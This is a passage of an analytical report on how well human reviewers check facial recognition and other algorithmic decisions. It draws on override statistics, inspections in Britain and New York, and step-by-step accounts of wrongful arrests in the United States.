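The log contains no false alerts, so readers cannot tell from it whether the reviewers would have rejected one. Two entries for 25 February also record an intervention and an arrest or other outcome but no alert. Staff may have stopped those people for another reason or made a mistake in the log. Anyone using the totals to judge the reviewers would first have to find out which.

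The table compares what the published figures show about false alerts and about the stops that followed them.

| System and period | Alerts | False alerts | Stops after false alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| London trials, June 2018 to February 2019 | 42 | At least 14 | 14 |
| South Wales trials, May 2017 to March 2018 | 2,900 | Not established | Not established |
| Metropolitan Police, September 2024 to September 2025 | Not in the headline figures | 10 | Not in the headline figures |
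| Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | Not in the headline figures | 1 | Not in the headline figures |
| Holyhead, November 2025 and February 2026 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Western Australia, five months in 2026 | 292 | 9 | Not in the headline figures |

Even with separate columns, the log records a rejected alert as false only because the officer rejected it, so an officer who wrongly rejects a correct match appears to have caught an error. The police could reduce this problem by having someone who does not know the officer's decision compare a sample of the rejected pairs again.

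### Two confirmations in New Zealand supermarkets

Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket company, tested live facial recognition in 25 shops in 2024. The watchlists contained people whom the shops had banned or linked to serious incidents. Two trained staff members had to agree on a match before anyone acted on it, much as Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires.

New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner reported in June 2025 that the cameras had scanned almost 226 million faces, counting repeat visits, and produced 1,742 alerts. Staff confirmed 1,208 of the alerts and declined to confirm the other 534 (31%), so they were not approving every alert.

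The two-person rule did not prevent every misidentification. In April 2024, staff at a supermarket in Rotorua mistook a Māori woman for someone on the watchlist and told her to leave, even though she offered identification. The company apologised and blamed human error.

The 31% is also hard to interpret. It includes any correct matches that staff rejected because they were unsure, and it leaves out wrong matches that both people accepted. To measure what the second person added, the company would have needed to record each person's answer separately.

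### Override rates in Spain and Poland

In some other public services, officials overrule the software much less often. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer answers questions about the case, the software proposes a risk level, and the officer can raise it. The level affects how much protection the woman receives. The Eticas Foundation, a Spanish organisation that examines algorithms, reported in 2022 after an external audit that officers kept the proposed level in 95% of cases.

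An override rate of 5% is as ambiguous here as it is in face matching. It also counts only upward corrections, because VioGén lets officers raise the risk level but not lower it. An officer who thought the software had overstated the danger would not be counted. The restriction makes sense as a precaution, because underestimating the danger can lead to a woman's death.

Later events are an imperfect check. If a woman with a low rating is attacked again, investigators can ask whether the officer overlooked a warning sign. But if a woman with a high rating comes to no harm, the rating may have been wrong or the police protection may have worked. Researchers would have to compare similar cases with different levels of protection to tell these apart.

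Poland's rate was lower still. From 2014, job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A clerk interviewed each person, entered the answers and could change the resulting profile. Clerks changed fewer than 1 in 100 profiles, according to official figures that the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, published in 2015.

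Here the reasons for the low rate are better known. Researchers found that clerks had little time to consider each case, feared criticism from their supervisors and believed that the software was objective. These findings are stronger evidence of rubber-stamping than the rate is, because they explain why a clerk who disagreed might have kept quiet. They still don't show how many profiles were wrong, because there was no plain fact about which kind of help an unemployed person should get, as there is about whether two faces match.

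Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the profiling rules in 2018, and the government abolished the system the following year. The Tribunal objected that the government had set out the scope of the data in a regulation rather than a statute, so it did not have to decide whether the clerks' review was real.

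## What inspectors found when they examined the checks

Override rates usually come from the organisations that run the systems. Inspectors can check those figures by reading case files, questioning staff and comparing what reviewers did with what the rules required. In 2025 and 2026, official bodies in Britain and New York examined how police use facial recognition, mostly for retrospective searches. The British inspection followed the discovery of a serious fault in the software.

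### Unequal errors in the Police National Database search

In December 2025 the UK government published tests of the algorithm, made by the German company Cognitec, that police use to search the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, ran the tests. One measure was the false positive identification rate, the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a candidate above the threshold. At a low threshold, this rate differed greatly between groups.

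| Person searched for | False positive identification rate | Searches with a false candidate, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 4 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 400 |
| Black | 5.5% | 550 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 40 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 990 |

The rate for Black women is 25 times the rate for Black men, which the average for Black people doesn't show. CaraComp's *AI Facial Recognition Bias* (2026), a post about the Metropolitan Police's phone trial, also highlights the 9.9% rate for Black women.

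Large disparities also occur in other products. According to a Federation of American Scientists analysis cited by CaraComp, the best-performing system as of March 2025 had a false positive rate for West African women over 65 that was 358 times its rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. This comparison uses two extreme groups, so it exaggerates the difference most people would experience, but it suggests that buying a more accurate algorithm may not remove the problem.

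The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, learned of the bias only a week before the results came out. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), Deputy Commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the office earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

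### The claim that trained people correct the bias

The official response relied on human review. *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*, a government summary of the tests, says the police were sure that "established training, processes and operational practices" protected people from the bias.

The claim has some merit, because a false candidate harms nobody if the person who runs the search rejects it, and investigators are supposed to look for other evidence before they arrest anyone. But it leaves open how good these people would have to be at catching false matches.

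If users wrongly accepted a quarter of the false candidates from the 10,000 searches in the table, as volunteers did in Howard and colleagues' experiment when a label read "same person", one white person would face a wrongly accepted match, compared with 100 Asian people and about 138 Black people. Users would have to reject more than 99% of the false candidates for Black people to bring the total down to 4, the number for white people before any review. No group of specialists in the laboratory experiments came close to that rate on difficult faces. Investigators could remove many of the remaining errors, but only if they make enquiries.

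The laboratory tested software, so its results cannot show how well people correct the software's errors. To support the official claim, researchers would need to have trained users review searches with known answers, then compare how often the users rejected false candidates from each ethnic group. The results of the passport staff in White and colleagues' study suggest that training records would not be enough.

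In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal refused to accept officers' review as a substitute for an inquiry into the software. By December 2025, an inquiry had found bias in the database search, and officials were again relying on human review.

However, they reissued guidance to police, and the National Police Chiefs' Council updated its equality assessments. The government also asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which inspects police in England and Wales, to examine the searches with support from the Forensic Science Regulator.

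### What the British inspectorate found

The inspectorate's report, published in November 2026, covered only retrospective searches by police forces and the National Crime Agency. Police ran 291,341 of these in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp. A possible match can be a stranger, so the 74% is not an accuracy rate. Somebody had to decide whether any of the faces was the right one in about 216,000 searches. At ten minutes per search, the comparisons alone would take about 36,000 hours.

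Some investigators who received results from retrospective facial recognition (RFR) "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence", according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), which summarises The Guardian's account of the report. They did not realise that they had to make further enquiries before taking action against someone.

The Home Office factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* describes officers sending images to someone trained to use the technology, but that training does little good if the investigator who gets the name back treats it as an identification. To prevent this, the Metropolitan Police's policy attaches a warning to each search report, which works only if the investigator reads it and knows what "intelligence" means in practice.

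The inspectors also found that some investigators did not always make enough enquiries to corroborate a match before acting on it. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on the match that they took what the inspectorate called "inappropriate investigative action".

The findings establish that over-reliance happens, but not how common it is. "Some investigators" and "a small number of cases" are hard to turn into a rate, because the number of bad cases that inspectors find depends on how many files they read and how complete those files are. CaraComp reports that police did not always log their use of the technology. If an officer acted on a match and left no record of the search, a file review would miss the case.

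A third weakness arose before human review, when some users uploaded unsuitable probe images, including blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. These images made the system less likely to return a reliable match. They also made review harder, because the reviewer had to compare the candidates with the same poor picture. Refusing to search with such images would prevent the problem but lose some leads.

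Forces had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted. The people in those photographs can still appear on a candidate list because they look like someone else. A reviewer who compares faces has no particular reason to notice that a photograph should have been deleted.

The inspectorate reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. This is worrying when investigators skip corroboration, because they then pass on the software's unequal errors uncorrected. According to Bot Mutiny, Pete Fussey, who had observed the London live trials, responded that meaningful human scrutiny is a legal requirement, yet the report contained examples of investigators taking the computer's suggestions at face value.

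Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, welcomed the inspectorate's recognition of the technology's "exciting possibilities". In 2025 the inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective searches and recommended that they check an investigation's images against the available databases before closing it, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025). Forces can search more and still review carefully if they add reviewers and training, but otherwise each reviewer will have less time for each list of possible matches.

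The inspectorate also wanted a clearer statutory framework, which the Home Office had promised a week earlier.

The official claim depended on established processes, and the inspectors found that some of the people meant to carry them out did not understand or follow them. These findings count against the claim but do not disprove it, because the inspectors did not measure how many false matches people caught.

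### The Information Commissioner's audits

The ICO audits police forces' compliance with data protection law, which covers matters such as necessity, accuracy, record-keeping and accountability. In August 2026 it published a report on what it expects of police who use facial recognition. It had audited five forces and found mixed compliance, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

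Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* quotes Keaney as saying that the audits revealed "inconsistencies" and that "significant improvements are still needed". Compliance was better for live use than for retrospective searches, possibly because a live deployment is a planned event with a commander, a written authorisation and usually some public attention. Retrospective searches happen at many desks on ordinary working days, and nobody outside the police sees them.

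Essex was an exception to this pattern. The ICO found a "reasonable" level of assurance for the force's live facial recognition and a "high" level for its retrospective searches, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police pause*. But Essex had already suspended its live deployments. It had carried out 77, the last on 26 August 2025, and the ICO audited it that November. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) says the force had paused after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks.

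The favourable rating seems to be a judgement of how Essex managed the risks. The force had noticed a possible problem, referred it to a working group and a strategic board, and stopped using the system, which is roughly what the EU's AI Act would require of a deployer. But "reasonable assurance" does not mean that decisions were reasonably accurate, and the rating does not show that officers at the 77 deployments had rejected the system's false alerts.

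Computer Weekly raised a similar problem with the summary of the first audit in the series, which recorded that forces had processes for assessing necessity but not how they made those assessments. An auditor can confirm that a form has a box for explaining why a search is necessary and that somebody filled it in. Finding out whether the answer ever stopped a search takes more work, such as counting refusals or having a second person judge the same requests without seeing the original decisions.

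The ICO said in March 2026 that Essex and Leicestershire were implementing the audits' recommendations, and some of the changes may improve review indirectly. For example, the ICO asked for clear senior responsibility, which gives a reviewer someone to tell when the system seems to be going wrong. The audits' main limitation as evidence is that a force can comply with data protection law without showing much good judgement.

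### Missing supervisors in New York

New York's police department (NYPD) has a stricter rule on paper than most British forces. After an analyst picks a candidate, a second member of the team must look at the match and a supervisor must approve it before it goes to detectives, according to CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026). The department's policy also describes a match as "solely an investigative lead and not probable cause for arrest".

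The city's Department of Investigation, whose Office of the Inspector General oversees the police, published a report on the policy on 17 November 2026. It found that the NYPD largely complied with the city's surveillance technology law, which requires the police to publish their policies. But it found gaps in training, oversight and record-keeping, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. The report made 17 recommendations, and the police said they were reviewing it.

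About a third of the Intelligence Division's searches in 2025 went ahead without a supervisor's review. CaraComp, citing Biometric Update, reports about 8,700 unreviewed searches, but attributes the year's total of roughly 26,000 searches to a different unit, the Facial Identification Section. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), citing the local news site Patch, attributes that total to the Intelligence Division.

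Patch's version fits the numbers better, because 8,700 is about a third of 26,000. For the other version to be right, the Intelligence Division would have had to run about 26,000 searches as well. In both accounts, the failure rate of about one third applies to the Intelligence Division, not the whole department, and neither gives a rate for the Facial Identification Section.

There is other evidence that the two units worked differently. The Legal Aid Society (2025), which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, alleged that a unit within the Intelligence Division produced matches after the Facial Identification Section had found none, and did not document its searches properly. If so, detectives could respond to an unsuccessful search by asking another unit to search again with fewer checks. A careful analyst who rejected every candidate would then have little power to protect an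 innocent person, which resembles what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.

A second search can be proper, since a unit with a different collection of photographs may find the right person where the first could not. But under the department's 2023 policy, which the Legal Aid Society quoted in a letter, any search outside the department's own photo repository needed case-specific approval from one of three very senior officials, for a reason that could be stated. Staff used the approval process at least some of the time. In 2025, according to CaraComp, one unit made nearly 100 approved requests to US Customs and Border Protection to search outside collections.

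CaraComp reports that investigators also broke the policy by searching with publicly available photographs of well-known people as stand-ins for a suspect. If the suspect looks a little like an actor and a man in the database looks a little like the same actor, the man may not look much like the suspect. A diligent supervisor could compare him with the actor's photograph, correctly conclude that the faces are similar, and still approve a worthless lead. To catch the error, the supervisor would have to know where the probe image came from.

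Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance biometrics it deploys* reports that the inspector general had also examined this policy in 2022. The office found then that the policy gave only "minimal information" about oversight and other matters, and that the office could not audit the search process, partly because staff altered some of the submitted images. Counting missing approvals four years later was progress, since it tested what staff did as well as what the policy said. The current version, NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026), dates from February 2026, after the searches in question.

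The missing approvals do not show how many matches were wrong. The report reproduces a Legal Aid letter describing the wrongful arrest of Trevis Williams, and Legal Aid counts seven such arrests in five years. But establishing that a missing review caused an arrest would require tracing that match through the department.

### Skipped checks and empty checks

Missing signatures are easy to count, but the count can be misleading because it doesn't show whether supervisors looked at what they signed.

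Suppose supervisors in each of two police units receive 120 wrong matches. In one unit, supervisors skip a third of their reviews but reject half of the wrong matches they examine. In the other, they review all the matches but reject only 5% of them.

| Unit | Reviews completed | Wrong matches rejected | Wrong matches sent to detectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips a third, checks the rest carefully | 67% | 40 | 80 |
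| Signs for everything, rarely looks | 100% | 6 | 114 |

The unit with the worse compliance record stops more than six times as many errors. If it completed every review to the same standard, it would stop 60 errors. The other unit's paperwork is already perfect, so requiring it to improve its paperwork would not stop any more errors.

The example assumes that the skipped matches are no more likely to be wrong than the others. But supervisors might skip urgent cases, where detectives are also most likely to act quickly, or obvious ones, where a review would add little. A missing signature can also mean that a supervisor reviewed the match and forgot to record it. Inspectors would need to find out why signatures were missing before judging how much harm resulted.

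Inspections may lead units that skipped checks to carry them out only on paper. A unit criticised for missing approvals can raise its approval rate within a week by telling supervisors to sign every file. Inspectors would then find full compliance on their next visit, even if no one had started comparing faces. A rising approval rate is convincing evidence of improvement only if the share of wrong matches sent to detectives also falls.

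The British inspectorate came closer to detecting empty checks because it asked what investigators understood. Someone who believes a match is already evidence has no reason to test it, however many forms they complete. But an investigator could correctly tell an inspector that a match is only a lead and still accept a weak one.

For a stronger test, inspectors could take a random sample of matches that reviewers had approved, mix in some known mismatches, and ask independent examiners to compare the faces without seeing the original decisions. If the examiners rejected many of the approved matches, inspectors would have evidence that the reviewers had judged poorly, even where their files were complete. Some of those disagreements would come from the examiners' own errors, which the known mismatches would help inspectors estimate.

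Police would also have to record what happened after each match. FutureScot's *Poor quality custody images risks facial recognition technology in Scotland* reports that Scotland's biometrics watchdog, in a joint review of retrospective searches, told Police Scotland to collect better data on the searches' effectiveness and to analyse the training needs of staff who regularly use them. If those data included the matches that later enquiries disproved, an inspector could find out who had approved each one and why.

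## Wrongful arrests and false alarms traced step by step

An audit can count skipped checks, while a case report shows how one wrong match got past each person who could have stopped it. Most of the detail in the American cases comes from lawsuits and campaigners, so much of it is one side's account. Prosecutors dropped the charges in all the arrests traced here, but most of the claims about police conduct have not gone to trial.

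### Robert Williams and the witness who saw only the video

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. He spent about 30 hours in custody, and prosecutors dropped the case two weeks after the arrest.

The state police had run a still from the shop's security video through their software, which returned an old driving licence photograph of Williams. They sent it to the Detroit police with a warning that it was only a lead. A detective then put the photograph in a line-up with five others. The witness worked for a security contractor and had not been in the shop during the theft. She had watched the same video, and picked Williams.

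According to the ACLU of Minnesota, police obtained the warrant using only the false match and the line-up. The magistrate therefore had what looked like two identifications, but both came from the same footage. Nobody had held the still next to Williams's face before the arrest. By his account, the detectives who questioned him realised the mistake when he did so himself.

Detroit's police chief blamed the investigation rather than the software, and his successor, James White, did the same three years later over the arrest of Porcha Woodruff. Police arrested Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, after a face match and a line-up in which the victim chose her picture. White said investigators had used improper procedures and done no follow-up (Michigan Public, 2023). His criticism was fair, since her visible pregnancy should have made them question whether she was the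 person in the footage. But in both cases the line-up, which was supposed to test the match, had appeared to confirm it.

### How a line-up can repeat the match

Detroit now restricts line-ups that follow a face match, because if the software picks an innocent lookalike, the witness may pick him too. The other photos make this mistake more likely, because police usually choose people who look like the suspect. If the suspect is innocent, he will probably resemble the culprit more than they do.

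The weight of the witness's choice depends on two probabilities. Let *g* be the chance that a witness picks the suspect if he is guilty, and *i* the chance that she picks him if he is innocent. By Bayes' rule,

odds of guilt after the choice = odds before × *g*/*i*

Suppose half of the matches that reach this stage are correct (even odds), and witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time. When the culprit is absent, suppose 30% of witnesses pick somebody anyway. If police suspected the innocent man for a reason unrelated to his face, those picks might spread evenly over six pictures, which makes *i* 5%. If he looks like the culprit, suppose *i* is 40%.

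| Why police suspected him | *g* | *i* | *g*/*i* | Chance that the person picked is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence unrelated to his face | 60% | 5% | 12 | 92% |
| A face search | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 60% |

The same choice by the same witness raises the chance of guilt from 50% to 92% in the first case but only to 60% in the second. These numbers are invented, and the true value of *i* for lookalikes found by software is unknown. But a detective who gives both choices the same weight will badly overrate the second.

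An officer who compares the two photographs himself has a similar problem, because the software chose the candidate for his resemblance to the person in the original image. In the cases of Nijeer Parks in New Jersey and Alonzo Sawyer in Maryland, an officer's visual confirmation replaced a line-up. Yu and Wessler report in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* that police in Parks's case also did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

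### Robert Dillon and the "93% match"

The best-documented Jacksonville case is that of Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida. In November 2023 a man tried to lure a girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from Dillon's home. Police arrested Dillon for it in August 2024. He is suing, and the table is based on the allegations in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which his lawyers filed in July.

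| Person | What they had before them | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| David Cohill, the officer who collected the footage | The restaurant's video on a computer screen | Photographed the screen with his phone |
| James Walters, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office | Low-resolution pictures of a face turned away and partly in shadow, and the search results | Reported "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon |
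| Scott O'Connell, the lead investigator | The match, Dillon's denial and several facts that counted against the match | Requested a line-up and later a warrant |
| The restaurant manager | Six photographs and a memory more than two months old | Picked Dillon and said she was "100%" sure |
| The prosecutors and the judge | O'Connell's application | Let the warrant go ahead |
| The deputy who made the arrest | The warrant, and denials from Dillon and his wife | Arrested him and said the investigation was "all Jacksonville" |

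O'Connell had the most information. On the day he received the match, he phoned Dillon, who told him he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. The manager had described the suspect as a regular customer, but Dillon lived 300 miles away. O'Connell also asked for a search of number-plate reader records, which found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county over three days. That search could not clear Dillon, since he might have travelled in another car, but together these facts gave strong grounds for doubt. The complaint alleges that O'Connell left all of them out of the warrant application.

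The judge therefore couldn't weigh evidence in the investigator's file. The application did include the 93% similarity score, which is easy to mistake for a probability. O'Connell allegedly never learned how many other candidates the search had returned or how they had scored.

Written policy at the Jacksonville Beach police required action to be based on "the agency's own identity determination" and not solely on the search results. An officer could reasonably think a line-up met that requirement. The policy gave no guidance on what counted as corroboration, and the complaint alleges that no supervisor reviewed the match, the line-up or the application. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October 2024, 59 days after the arrest.

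Each agency has put the responsibility on someone else. The Jacksonville Beach police said the decision to go ahead with a warrant belonged solely to the State Attorney's Office. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said he would "probably kick" an officer out of his office for bringing him a facial recognition hit as probable cause. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the database, said its results "are never 'matches'" and that the Jacksonville Beach officer had been wrong to treat one as probable cause.

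Police also deny relying on the software alone. They say two witnesses picked Dillon's photograph, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*, but the complaint describes only one. A second identification would be weaker evidence than it seems if both witnesses chose from a line-up built around the same lookalike.

### Two more arrests in Jacksonville

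In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville learned that the car he had bought from a stranger in a supermarket car park was stolen. Investigators compared security footage from the car park with photographs, and the search pointed to Jalil Richardson, who lived nearly 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina. Richardson's wife says officers told the family he was an "85% match", according to Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*.

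The buyer then picked Richardson from a photo line-up. The buyer was a better witness than the ones in the Williams and Dillon cases because he had dealt with the seller face to face, but he still chose the wrong man. Richardson spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and another 50 in Florida. Timecards showed that he had been at work in North Carolina at the time of the sale, and prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026.

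The sheriff's office objected to news reports that blamed AI for the arrest. It called facial recognition "just one tool in a large toolbox" and said the reports left out that the victim had picked Richardson from the line-up, according to Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*. The office is right that the victim also identified Richardson, but it treats the line-up as separate evidence even though he was in it only because of the facial recognition search.

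A third Jacksonville case came to light in September 2026. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, links the arrest of a 38-year-old man, identified only as Nick, to faulty use of facial recognition and a lack of investigative rigour. Webster-Bass (2026), in *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn't on list of unreliable cops*, reports that Nick was innocent and that the deputy who arrested him is not on the list of unreliable officers.

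### Trevis Williams and the search that found nothing

In 2025, a New York police detective investigating a case of public lewdness sent a video to the department's Facial Identification Section, which reported no match, apparently correctly. A few hours later, the same detective recorded a possible match with a photograph of Trevis Williams. The match had come from a unit in the Intelligence Division, according to the Legal Aid Society.

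The detective had her own note of the failed search and the victim's description of the man. Williams was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. A detective with the victim's statement can notice such a difference, which analysts comparing two faces may be unable to see. The victim then identified Williams in a procedure Legal Aid calls "unduly suggestive". He spent more than two days in jail after his arrest in April, and prosecutors dropped the case in July.

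The police department says it never uses facial recognition as the sole cause for an arrest, and that the technology has helped it close several high-profile violent cases (Gothamist's *Legal Aid Society calls for investigation into NYPD's use of facial recognition* (2025)). Even if both statements are true, Williams's arrest still depended on the search. The victim also identified him, so the match was not the sole cause, but without the match she would have had no photograph of Williams to identify.

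### Angela Lipps and a match from the next town

In July 2025, US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, on a warrant from Fargo, North Dakota, where police were investigating a series of bank frauds. Lipps says she had never been to North Dakota. She spent more than five months in custody.

The match came from police in the neighbouring city of West Fargo, who were working on a similar case. Ratanpal (2026) reported for MPR News that they ran the fake identity cards suspects had used through their own software. The photograph on a fake card may not show the person who presented it, in which case even a correct match will lead police to the wrong suspect. It is unclear whether that happened here. According to The Blaze, West Fargo's police chief said the software had found a potential suspect "with similar features to Angela Lipps", and that his officers had passed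 this on as intelligence at Fargo's request.

Fargo's detectives could have checked the basis for the match. Their chief, Dave Zibolski, later said they had wrongly assumed that West Fargo's report included enough corroboration. Neither he nor his senior colleagues had known that West Fargo owned facial recognition software (WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence*). Fargo police had at first said the match came from a tool at the state's intelligence centre, according to KVRR's *Fargo Police admit errors in Angela Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy*.

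Prosecutors then applied for the warrant and a judge found probable cause, a point Zibolski has stressed. FindLaw notes that Lipps spent part of her time in jail because she contested extradition. She was released after her lawyer produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. Like Richardson's timecards, the records did not depend on comparing faces and emerged only after the arrest.

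In mid-March 2026, Zibolski defended the investigation and said police did not know "definitively" whether Lipps was involved, according to WDAY Radio's *Chief Zibolski believes no mistakes were made in the Angela Lipps investigation*. On 24 March he admitted errors but said he had found nothing malicious, only "maybe a lack of knowledge or maybe an oversight" (KFGO (2026)).

The department now requires a commander's approval before each search, tracks all submissions, and accepts searches only from state or federal bodies, according to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026). But none of the directive's five requirements requires a detective to find independent evidence before asking for a warrant, which is where the Lipps investigation went wrong.

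Lipps sued the city and a detective, Lucas Heck, in September, alleging malicious prosecution and civil rights violations (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*). She is asking for $10 million. Fargo has asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026), and her claims about the detective's conduct remain allegations.

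An earlier case in Maryland shows how the source of a facial recognition match can go unmentioned as the match passes between organisations. A bank investigator emailed a picture of a fraud suspect to a national list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma. The investigator told police in one county that the name came from facial recognition software, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties heard only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first county's investigation.

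Williams spent six months in jail. Yu and Wessler, who work for the ACLU, tell this story from his side. If they are right, detectives in those two counties had no reason to suspect automation bias, because nobody had told them a machine was involved. The detectives may even have seen the first county's investigation as support for their own.

### The cancelled alert in Baltimore County

Reviewers can also catch an error without preventing its consequences. On 20 October 2025, a gun-detection system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student who was outside with friends after football practice. He had a crumpled crisp packet. Police arrived with guns drawn, made him kneel, handcuffed him and searched him.

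By then, reviewers had cancelled the alert. The principal told families in a letter that the school district's security staff had reviewed the alert and confirmed there was no weapon. But she had also received the alert and did not realise they had cancelled it. She reported it to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct for support.

| Person | What they had before them | What they did |
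|---|---|---|
| District security staff | The alert and its image | Found no gun and cancelled the alert |
| Principal | The alert, but not the knowledge that staff had cancelled it | Told the school's police officer |
| School's police officer | The principal's report | Called the precinct |
| Officers who responded | A report of a possible gun | Detained and searched the student |

Omnilert, which makes the system, said the process had worked as intended, and the police said their officers had responded appropriately to the information they had. Both defences are partly right. The software sent its alert for human review, the review was correct, and officers who believe a teenager has a gun will not approach him casually.

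Before anyone had reviewed the alert, it reached people who could call the police. A cancellation could protect the student only if it reached all of them before they acted. The London trials at Romford had the same weakness, because street officers did not have to wait for the control room's decision.

### What immigration officers do with Mobile Fortify

US immigration officers use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph a person's face and search government records for a match. Like British police with their phone app, they can check the result against the person in front of them.

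The main public evidence about how officers treat the app's results is second-hand. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said in 2025 that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officials had described an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. According to Thompson, they said an officer could ignore evidence of American citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app indicated the person was an alien.

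If that account of ICE's position is accurate, it is the opposite of the corroboration rules in Detroit and Maryland. The match would override independent evidence, and the officer holding the phone would have nothing to decide. An officer may have good reason to question a birth certificate, since it can be forged or belong to someone else, but a face match can't show that it is false.

In an Oregon court case, an official testified that scans of one detained woman had returned two different names. The second name was a clear reason for doubt, as in the Kentucky case. Thompson's statement describes a reported policy and this testimony describes a single encounter, so neither establishes how most officers behave.

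### How many wrongful arrests there have been

The ACLU had counted 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States by June 2026 (*Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, 2026). The count adds Richardson to the 14 people Yu and Wessler had named in April. In more than half of the cases, a witness picked the wrong person from a line-up held after the facial recognition match.

Dillon's lawyers have also given a higher count of "more than two dozen" cases since 2019, according to Minor (2026), in *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO after AI facial recognition*. The ACLU's 15 cases leave out Nick and the plaintiff in the Kentucky ruling, Alain Vizcay Osorio, who would bring the total to 17. Legal Aid counts seven wrongful arrests in New York alone, of which the ACLU includes only Trevis Williams's. If the other six meet the same standard, there are at least 23 known cases.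 The gap between the ACLU's count and the lawyers' may therefore be mostly due to which cases each accepts.

Defenders of the technology called Robert Williams's arrest an isolated mistake, and the error rate looks tiny when two dozen known wrongful arrests nationwide since 2019 are compared with the roughly 26,000 searches New York's police ran in 2025. Searches have also helped solve serious crimes, and wrongful arrests happened long before facial recognition, often because a witness was mistaken.

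Dividing known wrongful arrests by the number of searches gives a misleadingly low rate, because many searches produce no usable match and many matches lead to no arrest. It would be better to divide by the number of arrests that depended on a match, but police forces do not usually publish that figure.

The numerator, the count of known wrongful arrests, is also too low. A case becomes known only if the person can prove a mistake and finds out that police used facial recognition, which can take years. Police arrested Christopher Gatlin in St. Louis in August 2021, and the public learned of it in January 2025. For Kimberlee Williams, the delay was almost five years. Some of the wrongful arrests made in 2025 and 2026 are probably not publicly known yet.

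Some people may never be able to prove that they were misidentified. In 2015 a facial recognition search in Jacksonville led police to Willie Allen Lynch, whom they accused of selling $50 worth of crack cocaine. The algorithm gave the match a low confidence score, but an analyst sent officers his photograph and criminal history. Lynch said the match was false, and the court denied his request for records to challenge it. He is not among the 15, but he may have been guilty, and nobody outside the case can tell whether he should be included.

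Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, cites a Washington Post investigation as evidence that officers "routinely" arrest the likeliest match without investigating first. Guariglia's organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wants to ban police use of the technology. Even a long list of examples would not show how common such arrests are.

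Case reports can't supply that rate, because they include only errors that got past every check. When a witness looks at a line-up and says the man is not there, or a detective phones a suspect's employer and drops the lead, nobody is arrested or sues. Line-ups failed in more than half of the known cases, but that doesn't show how often they fail overall. The cases do show how a wrong match survives several human checks. In Dillon's and Trevis Williams's cases, the person who could have stopped it already had good reasons to doubt the match.

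## Designs that keep the reviewer's judgement independent

In several of these arrests, the people who checked the match started from someone else's answer. Reviewers are more likely to catch an error if they can reach their own answer. Whether they can depends on what they see, when they see it and how much time they have.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Reviewers could compare the faces and record an answer before the system shows its own. This is meant to prevent anchoring, in which the first information people receive pulls their later judgements towards it. In a retrospective search, the system can't hide its answer completely, because it selects every face on the candidate list for its likeness to the probe image. But it can hide the scores, the ranks and any "match" label.

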